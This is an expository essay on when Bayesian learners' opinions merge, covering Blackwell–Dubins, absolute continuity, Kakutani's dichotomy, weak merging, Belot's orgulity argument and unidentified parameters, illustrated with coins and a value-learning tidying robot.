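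Mutual absolute continuity can fail even when two forecasters hardly disagree. In *Convergence of opinions*, Vovk (2023) imagines two forecasters who agree except about two events. The first forecaster gives one event a probability of one in a million and the other zero, and the second does the reverse. The symmetric form of the theorem then no longer applies.

Vovk replaces the condition with a betting game. A sceptic bets against both forecasters at the odds their forecasts imply. Whenever the forecasts are far enough apart, the sceptic can bet so that the geometric mean of the two stakes grows by a fixed factor. So either the forecasts converge, or at least one forecaster loses without limit and is discredited. This result requires no assumption about which events have probability zero.

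### Two people and a coin

In QuantEcon's main example, a sceptic and an optimist disagree about $p$, the chance that a coin lands heads. Both have Beta priors, with densities proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$. The sceptic's prior is Beta(1, 8) and the optimist's is Beta(8, 1), so they expect heads 11% and 89% of the time respectively. Both densities are positive everywhere between 0 and 1, so each person is certain that their opinions will merge.

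Updating a Beta prior means adding the number of heads to $\alpha$ and the number of tails to $\beta$. After $n$ tosses with $k$ heads, the sceptic's probability of heads on the next toss is $(1+k)/(9+n)$ and the optimist's is $(8+k)/(9+n)$.

The whole-future distance $d_n$ is just as easy to compute here, because an endless run of tosses would determine $p$ exactly, as the long-run share of heads. The distance between the two forecasts of the future therefore equals the distance between the two posteriors for $p$. At the start it is 0.99. The two people disagree most about whether the long-run share of heads will be below one half. The sceptic gives this a probability of 0.996 and the optimist 0.004.

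QuantEcon simulated 600 tosses of a coin with $p = 0.65$, and 64.3% came up heads. The distance fell from 0.99 to 0.23. By then the two people nearly agreed about the next toss, giving heads probabilities of about 0.635 and 0.647. Most of the remaining distance came from their disagreement about the long run. The sceptic saw about a 62% chance that the long-run share of heads would be below 0.641, and the optimist about a 38% chance.

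The likelihood ratio also behaved as expected from step 2 of the proof. After 600 tosses the optimist had given the observed sequence about 59 times the probability that the sceptic had. This factor converges to a finite limit, so the optimist's early lead persists but stops growing. The limit depends only on the two prior densities at the true bias, and for $p = 0.65$ it is $(0.65/0.35)^7$, or about 76.

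Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover that simulation, because both people spread their priors over a continuum and so gave probability zero to the long-run share being exactly 0.65. Their opinions still merge because, by the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, both posteriors approach the same bell curve.

To test a case that the theorem covers, QuantEcon drew a new bias from the sceptic's prior for each of 80 simulated sequences. The distance averaged 0.489 after 500 tosses and 0.299 after 2,000. It was below 0.30 on 14% of the sequences at 500 tosses and on 68% at 2,000. On the five sequences where the distance fell most slowly, the coin came up heads less than 0.4% of the time. The optimist's prior density, $8p^7$, is tiny for such coins, so he needs to see many tails before he assigns them much probability.

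### How fast, and how smoothly

The theorem gives no rate. Vovk counts this as a big disadvantage, which his own version inherits: the result is "merely asymptotic".

A separate calculation for the Beta example shows that the distance between the two posteriors falls like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes about four times as many tosses. This is because the distance depends on the gap between the posterior means relative to the width of the posteriors. The gap is $7/(n+9)$, which shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, while the width shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. For a coin with $p = 0.65$, the distance is roughly $5.85/\sqrt{n}$. Its exact average is 0.519 after 100 tosses, 0.183 after 1,000 and 0.058 after 10,000.

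The theorem doesn't guarantee even this much for other streams of data. Suppose robots A and B agree about speed but give probabilities of 10% and 90% to the owner's weight on the neighbours being 3 rather than 0. Their stream begins with $N$ comparisons between options that differ only in speed, then continues forever with comparisons between options that differ in noise. The distance between their forecasts of the stream stays at 0.8 through the first $N$ comparisons and then starts to fall. The theorem holds for any $N$, so it puts no limit on how long the distance can stay at 0.8.

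The distance needn't fall steadily either, and new evidence can be expected to increase it. QuantEcon gives an example with five possible worlds:

| World | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First learner's probability ($P$) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second learner's probability ($Q$) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The initial distance is 0.2. From the first observation, both learners learn whether the true world is among the first two or the last three. If it is among the first two, the first learner is split evenly between worlds 1 and 2 while the second is certain of world 2, and the distance rises to 0.5. If it is among the last three, the distance falls to about 0.17. Before the observation, the first learner expects a distance of 0.3 and the second expects 0.233, so both expect the observation to increase the distance. Both learn the true world from the next observation,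 and the distance drops to zero.

In the Beta example this doesn't happen. QuantEcon checked every possible count of heads for up to 399 tosses, and in each case both people expected the next toss to reduce the distance. Liang describes a related result by Kartik, Lee and Suen. Suppose that higher signals always point towards higher values of some quantity, and that Bob's prior leans higher than Ann's throughout. Then each expects better evidence to bring the other's estimate closer to their own present one, though Liang remarks that only one of them can be right.

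### What the theorem covers

The theorem covers only events that someone who had seen the whole infinite sequence of observations could confirm or rule out. For the tidying robot, it covers whether the owner will pick the faster run tomorrow and whether the owner will do so in more than 80% of all future comparisons, but not necessarily what the owner values.

This restriction is easy to overlook in the coin example, because the tosses eventually reveal the bias, and people who agree about all future tosses must also agree about the bias. Liang separates the two kinds of agreement by comparing the Blackwell–Dubins theorem with an older theorem of Doob's, in which a learner's posterior concentrates on the true parameter. Doob's theorem also assumes that different parameter values give the data different distributions. Even then, it allows exceptions that have probability zero under the learner's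 prior. Merging about future observations doesn't require this assumption, because it doesn't involve the parameter.

The proof shows where an attempt to extend the theorem to values would break down. Suppose robots A and B see only speed comparisons, for ever. Include the weight $w_2$ among the things they have probabilities for, and let $Z$ be the ratio of B's probability to A's for the weight and the whole sequence together. It is 9 if $w_2 = 3$ and 1/9 if $w_2 = 0$. The robots predict every comparison identically, so $Z_n$ stays at 1 and never approaches $Z$, and step 2 fails. The formula in step 3 then gives

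$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(0.1 \times |9 - 1| + 0.9 \times |\tfrac{1}{9} - 1|\big) = 0.8$$

after any number of comparisons. That is the original distance between their beliefs about $w_2$, while the distance between their forecasts of the feedback is zero.

The theorem therefore covers a person's values only if the endless stream of feedback would reveal them. This can be true even when the relevant feedback is rare. If one comparison in a thousand were between a fast, noisy run and a slower, quiet one, the owner's long-run rate of choosing the quiet run in those comparisons would reveal $w_2$ to the robots, provided they already knew $w_1$ and had the right feedback model. They would then eventually have to agree about the neighbours. But if the manufacturer included only twenty such comparisons and then returned to speed-only ones, the robots' beliefs about $w_2$ would stop changing after the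 twentieth answer, and any remaining difference between them would be permanent.

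## How much absolute continuity asks for

When only finitely many outcomes are possible, two learners can satisfy absolute continuity by giving every outcome some probability, which rules out little besides dogmatism. The condition is more demanding over infinite sequences, because every learner has to give probability zero to an enormous number of events, and two reasonable people may not choose the same ones.

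Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, warn against carrying intuitions over from the finite case. With finitely many outcomes, a uniform prior seems as open-minded as a prior can be, and every distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to it. But the uniform distribution over infinite sequences of heads and tails describes independent tosses of a fair coin, so it gives probability one to the long-run share of heads being exactly one half.

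### Certain of different coins

The two people who are certain of a coin's bias, one that it is 0.30 and the other that it is 0.75, have only one hypothesis each, so neither ever updates. As QuantEcon notes, the distance between their forecasts therefore stays at 1, however many tosses they watch. Both give positive probability to every finite run of heads and tails, so they disagree about what is possible only for the infinite sequence as a whole.

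Miller and Sanchirico turn disagreements like this into bets. Suppose the first person pays the second \$2.11 whenever the coin lands heads, and the second pays the first \$2.33 whenever it lands tails. Each expects to gain about a dollar per toss. By the law of large numbers, each is certain that they will average that gain in the long run and that the other will not.

The same construction works whenever two learners keep disagreeing by at least some fixed amount. They can make an endless series of bets that each is sure of winning on average, so at least one of them is certain of something to which the other gives probability zero. This is a second proof of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. Miller and Sanchirico think it makes the theorem less impressive, because assuming absolute continuity is very close to assuming that the learners will agree.

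The same is true of the robot with $w_2$ fixed at zero. It is wrongly certain that its owner will pick the faster run equally often in both kinds of mixed comparison, so the distance between its forecast of the whole future and the true distribution is 1 from the first comparison onwards.

### Kakutani's dichotomy

Two forecasters might also disagree by an amount that shrinks over time. For independent observations, a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1948 determines whether it shrinks fast enough. Suppose that the forecasters' distributions for observation $m$ have densities $p_m$ and $q_m$, and that they agree about which values each single observation could take. The Hellinger affinity measures how much the two densities overlap:

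$$\rho_m = \int \sqrt{p_m(x)\,q_m(x)}\;dx$$

The Hellinger affinity $\rho_n$ between the two forecasters' distributions for the $n$th observation is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they are mutually singular. By Kakutani's theorem, if the infinite product $\rho_1 \rho_2 \rho_3 \cdots$ is positive, each forecaster's distribution over whole sequences is absolutely continuous with respect to the other's, and their forecasts merge. If the product is zero, the distributions over whole sequences are mutually singular, and the distance between the forecasts stays at 1.

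QuantEcon's example uses bell curves with standard deviation 1. The first forecaster thinks every observation has mean 0, and the second thinks observation $m$ has mean $\mu_m$. Then $\rho_m = e^{-\mu_m^2/8}$, so the product is positive exactly when the squares of the $\mu_m$ have a finite sum.

| Difference in means, $\mu_m$ | Sum of $\mu_m^2$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| $c$ | infinite | mutually singular, distance always 1 |
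| $c/\sqrt{m}$ | infinite | mutually singular, distance always 1 |
| $c/m$ | $c^2\pi^2/6$ | forecasts merge |

In the middle row, with $c = 2$, the two means differ by only 0.02 at the ten-thousandth observation, and the forecasters' probabilities for any event about that observation differ by at most 0.008. But infinitely many such differences are still to come, and together they would eventually make it possible to tell which forecaster was right. In the last row, again with $c = 2$, the distance is 0.80 at the start, 0.24 after 10 observations and 0.08 after 100.

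Neither forecaster learns anything in these examples, since each believes the observations are independent with known means. When their forecasts merge, it is because they agreed closely enough about the distant future to begin with.

### A smooth prior and a fixed truth

Absolute continuity can also fail for learners who aren't dogmatic. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 0.65, as in QuantEcon's simulation, and a learner starts with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The true distribution is not absolutely continuous with respect to hers, because she gives probability zero to a long-run share of heads of exactly 0.65.

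The Blackwell–Dubins theorem therefore doesn't imply that her forecasts will merge with the truth, and they never do. After any number of tosses her posterior is still smooth, so she gives that share probability zero and the distance remains 1. Her forecast for the next toss nevertheless converges to 0.65.

This concerns events that nobody will ever observe, but it has a finite counterpart. Suppose a coin's true bias is 0.65 and the learner has seen 10,000 tosses, 65% of them heads. Her uncertainty about the bias has a standard deviation of about 0.005, which hardly matters for predicting the next toss. But it matters a great deal for predicting whether the share of heads in the next million tosses will be within 0.001 of 0.65. The true probability is about 96%, while hers is about 17%, because her uncertainty about the bias is ten times as large as the chance variation in an average of a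 million tosses. More data would fix this forecast, but however much data she has, she will get some longer-run forecast badly wrong.

She could satisfy the theorem's condition by putting positive probability on the exact true value. Game theorists call this a "grain of truth", meaning that the learner's distribution is a mixture of the true distribution and something else. This is easy if she knows the bias is one of finitely many values. Miller and Sanchirico object that with uncountably many candidates, only countably many can have positive probability, so the learner would have to know a great deal about the truth before the first observation. An owner's weight on the neighbours could be any real number, so a manufacturer has no obvious way to choose which values get positive probability.

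### Weaker kinds of merging

The learner with the smooth prior does predict the next toss well, and for many purposes that is enough. Kalai and Lehrer (1992) extended the Blackwell–Dubins theorem with applications in mind such as players in an endless game who converge to an equilibrium. Their notion of weak merging requires agreement only about the next observation. If each observation has finitely many possible values, the requirement is that

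$$\max_y \big|\,P(x_{n+1} = y \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) - Q(x_{n+1} = y \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\,\big| \to 0$$

with $Q$-probability one. Forecasts that merge weakly also come to agree about the next ten observations, or any other fixed number, though not about the whole future at once.

Weak merging covers the smooth prior and the fixed coin, and also the bell curves whose means differ by $c/\sqrt{m}$. It doesn't cover the two people when one is certain of 0.30 and the other of 0.75. Weak merging is enough for a robot that only needs to predict its owner's next few answers.

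Lehrer and Smorodinsky, in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, relax the requirement further. Almost weak merging allows near-term forecasts to disagree occasionally, as long as the share of occasions when they do shrinks to zero. It holds in many cases without absolute continuity. It is enough that the learner's prior is "diffused around" the true process, meaning roughly that every neighbourhood of the truth gets positive probability. So a learner who follows Cromwell's rule on a continuum can often expect good short-term predictions most of the time, even without the stronger guarantee.

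The stronger guarantee needs a condition close to absolute continuity, so a result that assumes substantially less must have a weaker conclusion. Pomatto and colleagues prove that if $P$ gives every finite history positive probability and its forecasts merge with those of $Q$, then $Q$ must be absolutely continuous with respect to $P$.

### Priors drawn at random

If merging needs absolute continuity, it matters how common absolute continuity is. Miller and Sanchirico suggest picturing the possible sequences as paths through an endlessly branching tree. A distribution over sequences of zeros and ones is then equivalent to a list that gives, for each finite history, the probability that the next observation is a one. Any such list defines a distribution. Bayes' rule doesn't require the probabilities after one history to be related to those after another, so a prior under which past observations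 carry no information about future ones is as coherent as any other.

A follow-up, *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997), considers two people whose priors are drawn at random from some population. Under broad assumptions about the population, the probability that the two have any chance of merging even weakly is zero. Their distributions are almost surely mutually singular.

An example in Miller and Sanchirico (1997) shows why. Everyone in the population gives each branch a probability of either 1/3 or 2/3, chosen by a separate fair coin toss for each person and each history. Along any sequence, two such people will disagree by 1/3 at about half of the histories, so their forecasts never converge.

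How much this proves depends on whether real priors resemble random ones. The theorem assumes that, along each sequence, the population's branch probabilities either don't bunch up around particular values, or keep varying and are nearly independent at widely separated times. Neither condition holds for people who think they are watching a coin of unknown bias and have moderate priors about it, because after a long history all their forecasts lie close to the observed share of heads.

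Value-learning systems usually resemble the second population, since their designers tend to choose a finite list of weights and the same Bradley–Terry feedback model. Miller and Sanchirico accept that absolute continuity is reasonable when everyone thinks the observations are independent draws from one distribution with finitely many unknown parameters. Their result is better read as showing that agreement comes from a shared model of how the data arise, which Bayes' rule doesn't supply. Two learners who share a model can expect to agree, but two designers with different feedback models have no similar assurance.

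### Consensus or polarization

Absolute continuity can also hold in part. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, ask what happens then. Any distribution $Q$ can be split into two pieces relative to $P$:

$$Q = \delta\,Q_a + (1-\delta)\,Q_s$$

Here $Q_a$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, $Q_s$ and $P$ are mutually singular, and $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that Nielsen and Stewart call the degree of absolute continuity. Suppose that $P$ gives positive probability to every finite history that $Q$ does, and that the observations eventually settle every event the two learners have opinions about. Then

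$$Q(d_n \to 0) = \delta, \qquad Q(d_n \to 1) = 1 - \delta$$

The second learner is certain that the two of them will end up either in complete agreement or as far apart as possible. She gives probability zero to the distance settling at, for example, 0.6, or moving up and down forever.

The proof treats $Q$ as a mixture in which a coin with bias $\delta$ selects either $Q_a$ or $Q_s$. If the coin selects $Q_a$, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies. If it selects $Q_s$, some event has probability one under $Q_s$ and zero under $P$, and conditioning never changes either probability.

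The man and woman in QuantEcon's coin exercise illustrate the law. She was sure that the coin favoured tails, and he gave that a probability of 1/2. His degree of absolute continuity with respect to her is therefore 1/2, and he correctly thinks their forecasts are as likely to merge as to move to opposite extremes. Likewise, a robot that gives probability 0.3 to $w_2 = 0$ would give probability 0.7 to polarizing with an otherwise identical robot that has $w_2$ fixed at zero, if both see many comparisons that differ in noise.

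Nielsen and Stewart also show that ordinary finite evidence can make two Bayesians disagree more. One of their examples carries over to robots A and B, who give probabilities of 10% and 90% to the owner caring about the neighbours. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin that has nothing to do with the owner. Before the toss, both robots give a probability of exactly 1/2 to the event that either the coin lands heads and the owner cares, or it lands tails and the owner doesn't. If the coin lands heads, A's probability for this event drops to 10% and B's rises to 90%. Neither robot has made a mistake. After heads, the event is true only if the owner cares, and the robots already disagreed about that.

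Nielsen and Stewart see no way to make it a requirement of rationality that people's priors be absolutely continuous with respect to one another. Such a rule would have to specify a distribution with respect to which everyone's prior should be absolutely continuous, and on large spaces no single distribution works for all priors. The philosopher John Earman has suggested that shared decisions about which hypotheses get probability zero might help define a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart answer that this would make agreement within the community true partly by definition.

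### Doob's theorem and its exceptions

Two learners can agree and both be wrong, so we may also want their beliefs to converge to the truth. Doob's 1949 theorem guarantees this when the data can reveal the parameter, except for a set of parameter values to which the learner's prior assigns probability zero.

The learner's own prior gives that set probability zero, so the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. For the robot with $w_2$ fixed at zero, the exceptional set includes every owner who cares about the neighbours. Nielsen and Stewart quote Clark Glymour's 1980 complaint that the convergence theorem shows only that rational Bayesians are certain they will reach the truth, not that they will reach it. A robot's confidence that it will eventually learn its owner's values is therefore no evidence that it will.

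This is easy to fix for a coin of unknown bias, since a prior that gives every interval positive probability has no exceptions. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1986 that the same remedy doesn't work everywhere. In their example, as summarized by QuantEcon, a statistician wants to estimate a quantity from measurements that contain errors, and doesn't know how the errors are distributed. The unknown is now an entire distribution as well as a number, which makes the model infinite-dimensional. For the error distribution she uses a Dirichlet process, a standard prior over whole distributions. Her posterior can fail to concentrate on the true value of the quantity even when the truth lies in the support of her prior, meaning that the prior gives every neighbourhood of the truth positive probability.

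Part of the difficulty is that "neighbourhood" is ambiguous for distributions. Two error distributions may give similar probabilities to every ordinary interval yet assign very different likelihoods to long runs of data. A prior can give positive probability to every neighbourhood defined by interval probabilities and none to some of the neighbourhoods that matter for updating. A designer who distrusts the Bradley–Terry model might want to replace it with a broad prior over every way people could make mistakes. Value inference would then be in the kind of setting where Diaconis and Freedman found their counterexamples, and full support would no longer guarantee success.

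### Belot's charge of immodesty

In 2013, the philosopher Gordon Belot objected to Bayesianism on the grounds that the learner is certain of success. His objection is known as the orgulity argument, after an old word for pride. This account follows Nielsen and Stewart's *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*.

Suppose a robot watches an endless series of choices between a noisy run and a quiet one, and considers the hypothesis that from some point on its owner will always choose the quiet run. The convergence theorem implies that the robot is certain its probability for this hypothesis will go to one if the hypothesis is true and to zero if it is false. Suppose also that the robot is open-minded, meaning that after any history, some continuation would make it confident of the hypothesis and another would make it doubtful. A sequence of choices could then push its probability above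 90%, then below 10%, and back again, without end, so that the robot never converges.

Belot points out that the sequences on which the robot fails are typical in a topological sense. A set of sequences is nowhere dense if every finite history has a finite continuation that rules out every sequence in the set. A countable union of nowhere dense sets is meager, and the complement of a meager set is comeager. Topologists often regard meager sets as small and comeager sets as large. The sequences on which the robot fails form a comeager set because, after any finite history, the choices can continue in a way that makes the robot's probability swing once more. Yet the robot has to give this set probability zero, and Belot argues that Bayesianism thereby forbids a reasonable modesty.

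Several critics took Belot to mean that a rational person must give positive probability to every comeager set. That rule would be hard to defend. The sequences in which the share of heads tends to one half form a meager set, so the rule would make it irrational to believe that a coin is fair. Nielsen and Stewart read him as claiming only that modesty should sometimes be permissible. They compare this claim to Bruno de Finetti's argument about a lottery with one ticket for each integer. Nobody has to believe that such a lottery is fair, but de Finetti thought that a theory of rationality shouldn't prohibit that belief, as countable additivity does.

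Adam Elga's 2016 reply also gives up countable additivity. He argued that a probability that is only finitely additive can give positive probability to a comeager set on which the learner would fail, so a Bayesian who accepts such probabilities can be modest. Critics complained that Elga's example was modest about only one hypothesis. Nielsen and Stewart responded with uncountably many finitely additive priors, each of which gives positive probability to every comeager set on which a learner using it would fail. Each mixes an ordinary prior with one that gives every comeager set probability one.

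This answers Belot, but the Blackwell–Dubins theorem can fail without countable additivity. Simon Huttegger replies instead that topology has no bearing on what anyone should believe. Nielsen and Stewart are sympathetic to this, and Belot does seem to owe an explanation of why confidence should follow topological size. Without one, the fair coin example shows that a sequence can be "typical" in the topological sense even though nobody has any reason to expect it.

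Recent work has examined how much convergence a Bayesian keeps after giving up countable additivity, as Elga suggests. Michael Nielsen (2021) proposed two conditions as necessary and sufficient, under finite additivity, for posteriors to approach the truth uniformly outside an event of arbitrarily small probability. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, show that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Their counterexample satisfies both, but its posteriors converge with probability one without converging uniformly in the required sense. They also construct a prior that isn't countably additive but whose posteriors still converge to the truth with probability one for every event, so giving up countable additivity allows a Bayesian to be modest about reaching the truth but doesn't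 guarantee it.

Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, study forecasters whose probabilities a computer could calculate. They characterize two standard notions of a random sequence, roughly a sequence that passes every computable test for suspicious patterns, by the way suitably compatible forecasters merge weakly along it. This replaces "with probability one" with a description of the individual sequences on which agreement occurs. For a fair coin, those sequences have probability one but form a meager set, so they are still large by one of Belot's notions of size and small by the other.

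Belot's charge also has a limit that matters for value inference. Nielsen and Stewart point out that the certainty he objects to, like merging, applies only to hypotheses that the full sequence of observations would settle. Robot A sees only speed comparisons, so it is instead certain that it will never learn whether its owner cares about the neighbours.

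## Parameters that the data never reach

Statisticians call a parameter like $w_2$ in the speed-only comparisons unidentified, because no value of it makes the data more probable than any other. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, call two parameter values observationally equivalent if they give the data the same distribution, and call a model identified if no two values are equivalent. The definition doesn't depend on sample size, so collecting more data of the same kind can't separate equivalent values.

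### Splitting the parameter

To see how Bayes' rule affects beliefs about an unidentified parameter, we can split the unknowns into an identified part $\phi$, which determines the distribution of the data, and the rest, $\lambda$. For a robot that sees only speed comparisons, $\phi$ is $w_1$ and $\lambda$ is $w_2$.

The split is often harder to spot. San Martín and González (2010), in *Bayesian identifiability*, discuss a medical test of unknown accuracy. Three unknowns determine how often the test comes back positive: the share of people who have the disease, the share of sick people it detects, and the share of healthy people it clears. Suppose that 20% of people test positive. It could be that 20% have the disease and the test is perfect, or that 12.5% have it and the test is right 90% of the time for sick and healthy people alike. Testing more people makes the estimate of the 20% more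 precise but can't distinguish between these explanations. Here $\phi$ is the overall rate of positive results, not any of the three quantities a doctor would ask about.

By the definition of $\phi$, the likelihood depends on $\phi$ alone:

$$p(D \mid \phi, \lambda) = p(D \mid \phi)$$

Any prior factors into $p(\phi)\,p(\lambda \mid \phi)$. The second factor is the conditional prior, the learner's belief about the unidentified part for each value of the identified part. Bayes' rule then gives

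$$p(\phi, \lambda \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \phi)\,p(\phi)}{p(D)} \times p(\lambda \mid \phi)$$

The fraction is the posterior for $\phi$. Dividing both sides by it leaves

$$p(\lambda \mid \phi, D) = p(\lambda \mid \phi)$$

This equality holds exactly for any number of observations. The data can change the learner's beliefs about $\phi$, but not its beliefs about $\lambda$ given $\phi$.

The learner's overall belief about $\lambda$ is an average of conditional priors, weighted by the posterior for $\phi$:

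$$p(\lambda \mid D) = \int p(\lambda \mid \phi)\,p(\phi \mid D)\,d\phi$$

As data accumulate, $p(\phi \mid D)$ usually concentrates on the true value $\phi_0$, so the average of $p(\lambda \mid \phi)$ over it approaches $p(\lambda \mid \phi_0)$. The prior for $\phi$ therefore washes out, but the conditional prior for $\lambda$ at $\phi_0$ remains however much data we collect.

Statisticians took some time to agree on whether identification concerns the prior, the likelihood or the posterior, and *How likelihood and identification went Bayesian* describes their debate. Joseph Kadane argued in the 1970s that identification is a property of the likelihood, and therefore the same for Bayesians as for everyone else. *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (Poirier, 1998) works through the Bayesian consequences in a series of examples. *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability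 and Prior Information* (Gustafson, 2005) shows that ordinary large-sample theory applies to the posterior mean of an unidentified parameter once one rewrites that mean in terms of $\phi$. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) derives a large-sample approximation to the whole posterior distribution.

### Heads for ever

Suppose Ruth and Omar learn about a coin only through a reporter, and every report is "heads". They consider three explanations: a fair coin with an honest reporter, a coin that always lands heads, and a fair coin with a reporter who passes on only the heads. They cannot tell when a toss goes unreported.

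| | Fair coin, honest reporter | Coin always lands heads | Fair coin, selective reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of $n$ reports of heads in a row | $2^{-n}$ | 1 | 1 |
| Ruth's prior | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Omar's prior | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Ruth's posterior in the long run | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| Omar's posterior in the long run | 0% | 33% | 67% |

After ten reports of heads, Ruth and Omar both give the honestly reported fair coin a probability of only 0.07%. But every report is certain to be heads if the coin always lands heads or if the reporter is selective, so the likelihood ratio between those two hypotheses is always one. Ruth initially considered the always-heads coin twice as probable as the selective reporter, Omar considered it half as probable, and the reports never change either ratio.

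Ruth and Omar agree about the reports from the start, when both give a probability of 40% to reports that look like fair tosses and 60% to heads for ever. The total variation distance between their forecasts of the reports is therefore always zero. But the distance between their beliefs about the cause grows from 0.2 to 0.33, because the evidence eliminates the one explanation whose probability they agreed on. So although they agree about the next report, they disagree about the next toss. In the long run, Ruth gives heads a probability of 83% and Omar gives it 67%.

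San Martín and González analyse a small model with the same structure, in which two of three parameter values give the data the same distribution. They show that the prior alone determines how the pair's posterior probability is divided between the two values. They conclude that it isn't worth calculating the two probabilities separately and that the analyst should merge the two values into one.

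That is good advice when nobody needs to distinguish them, but someone betting on the coin does, and so does a robot deciding whether to vacuum late in the evening. One reason Florens and Simoni mention for keeping an unidentified parameter in a model is that the loss from a wrong decision may depend on it.

### When the prior links the weights

So far, $w_1$ and $w_2$ have been independent under the robot's prior, so $p(w_2 \mid w_1)$ is just $p(w_2)$ and speed comparisons never change the robot's beliefs about $w_2$.

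Suppose instead that the manufacturer expects owners who care about speed to care about the neighbours too. The robot's prior for each weight is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between the weights is 0.5. The conditional prior is then

$$w_2 \mid w_1 \sim N(0.5\,w_1,\; 0.75)$$

The robot watches speed comparisons until it is practically certain that $w_1 = 2$. By then, its mean for $w_2$ has moved from 0 to 1, and its variance for $w_2$ has fallen from 1 to 0.75. Throughout, the variance of $w_2$ equals 0.75 plus a quarter of the remaining variance of $w_1$, so further speed comparisons can't push it below 0.75.

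The robot now thinks that its owner probably cares about the neighbours, although it has never seen a comparison that involved them. To see where this belief came from, give the same comparisons to robots with different correlations in their priors:

| Prior correlation | Mean of $w_2$ | Variance of $w_2$ | Probability that $w_2 > 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 88% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
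| −0.5 | −1 | 0.75 | 12% |

All three robots learn the same $w_1$ from the same answers and predict future speed comparisons equally well. Their beliefs about $w_2$ differ only because their designers chose different correlations.

Whether to call this learning about $w_2$ is partly a matter of terminology. Florens and Simoni point out that if one averages the likelihood over the identified parameter, the result can depend on the unidentified one, and in that sense the data are informative about it. For the robot, the averaged likelihood is

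$$p(D \mid w_2) = \int p(D \mid w_1)\,p(w_1 \mid w_2)\,dw_1$$

Once the comparisons have fixed $w_1$ at 2, the apparent likelihood for $w_2$ is proportional to $p(w_1 = 2 \mid w_2)$, which is part of the prior. It peaks at $w_2 = 4$ if the prior correlation is 0.5, peaks at −4 if the correlation is −0.5, and is flat if there is no correlation. San Martín and González think analysts should warn users about this, because the data update only the identified parameter.

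I would be wrong to treat every such correlation as arbitrary, since a manufacturer might have measured it.

If the 0.5 came from a thousand owners who had answered both kinds of comparison, a mean of 1 is a sensible guess about a new owner with $w_1 = 2$, based on evidence about other people. If an engineer picked 0.5 for convenience, the mean of 1 is the engineer's guess. Either way, an owner who doesn't fit the pattern can't correct the robot by answering more questions about speed.

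Under the robot's prior, the owner's departure from the pattern, $w_2 - 0.5\,w_1$, is independent of $w_1$, with mean 0 and variance 0.75, and its distribution stays the same after any number of speed comparisons. Poirier notes that a proper prior (one whose total probability is one) always makes it possible to analyse an unidentified model, but that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because the data are uninformative about some quantity, such as this departure.

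A stronger correlation reduces the leftover variance, which is $1 - \rho^2$ for a correlation of $\rho$. The variance reaches zero only if $\rho$ is 1 or −1, and then the prior gives probability zero to every pair of weights off a single line. San Martín and González make the general point that a prior, however concentrated, doesn't identify an unidentified parameter unless it rules some possibilities out. In one of their examples, the observations determine the size of a number but not its sign. A prior that excludes negative numbers settles the sign, but it violates Cromwell's rule.

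Florens and Simoni found an exception in models with infinitely many unknowns. If $\phi$ is an infinite list of numbers drawn from a bell curve and $\lambda$ is the width of that curve, anyone who knew the whole list could work out the width, even with an open-minded prior about it. They say that in models with finitely many parameters, only a degenerate prior has this effect, and the resulting identification is "completely artificial". A robot with two weights has finitely many parameters, so only this artificial kind of identification is possible.

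### The identified set

The identified set contains all the parameter values that fit the true distribution of the data equally well. If a robot has learned $w_1 = 2$ from speed comparisons, the identified set contains every pair of weights with $w_1 = 2$, and $w_2$ can take any value.

In other problems the data restrict a parameter to a range of values. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (Jiang, 2018) includes an example with numbers that have been rounded down. If a survey records ages in completed years and the average is 40, the true average age is between 40 and 41, and a larger survey of the same kind wouldn't narrow that range. Jiang shows that in such problems the posterior approaches a distribution related to the prior cut off at the edges of this range, called the identified set.

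In *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models*, Gustafson (2011) asks whether the shape of the posterior inside the set is useful. One of his examples is a medical trial in which some people ignore their assignment. Never-takers refuse the treatment, always-takers get it regardless, and compliers follow their assignment. The aim is to estimate the treatment's average effect on everyone. The trial can't show how never-takers would do with the treatment or how always-takers would do without it, so even unlimited data only narrow the average effect to an interval. If 60% of people are compliers, the interval is 0.4 wide, for instance from 0.3 to 0.7.

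With uniform priors on the two missing success rates, the limiting posterior is a flat-topped hump over that interval. Its shape depends on how the other 40% of people divide into always-takers and never-takers. The flat top is wider with 5% always-takers and 35% never-takers than with 15% and 25%, although the interval is the same. The trial data reveal these percentages, so they can affect the posterior's shape inside the identified set. They do so by determining $\phi$, which fixes which slice of the conditional prior applies but doesn't change any slice.

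Gustafson then compared methods by the probability density they assign to the true effect, assuming unlimited data. The full posterior's density at the truth was typically 2.4% higher than that of the best method that uses only the interval. That method did about 9% better than spreading probability evenly over the interval. But he drew the true effects from the same prior that the Bayesian methods used, and he acknowledges that this is why using the prior helps so much. For the tidying robot, the posterior's shape would help to the extent that owners resemble random draws from the manufacturer's prior.

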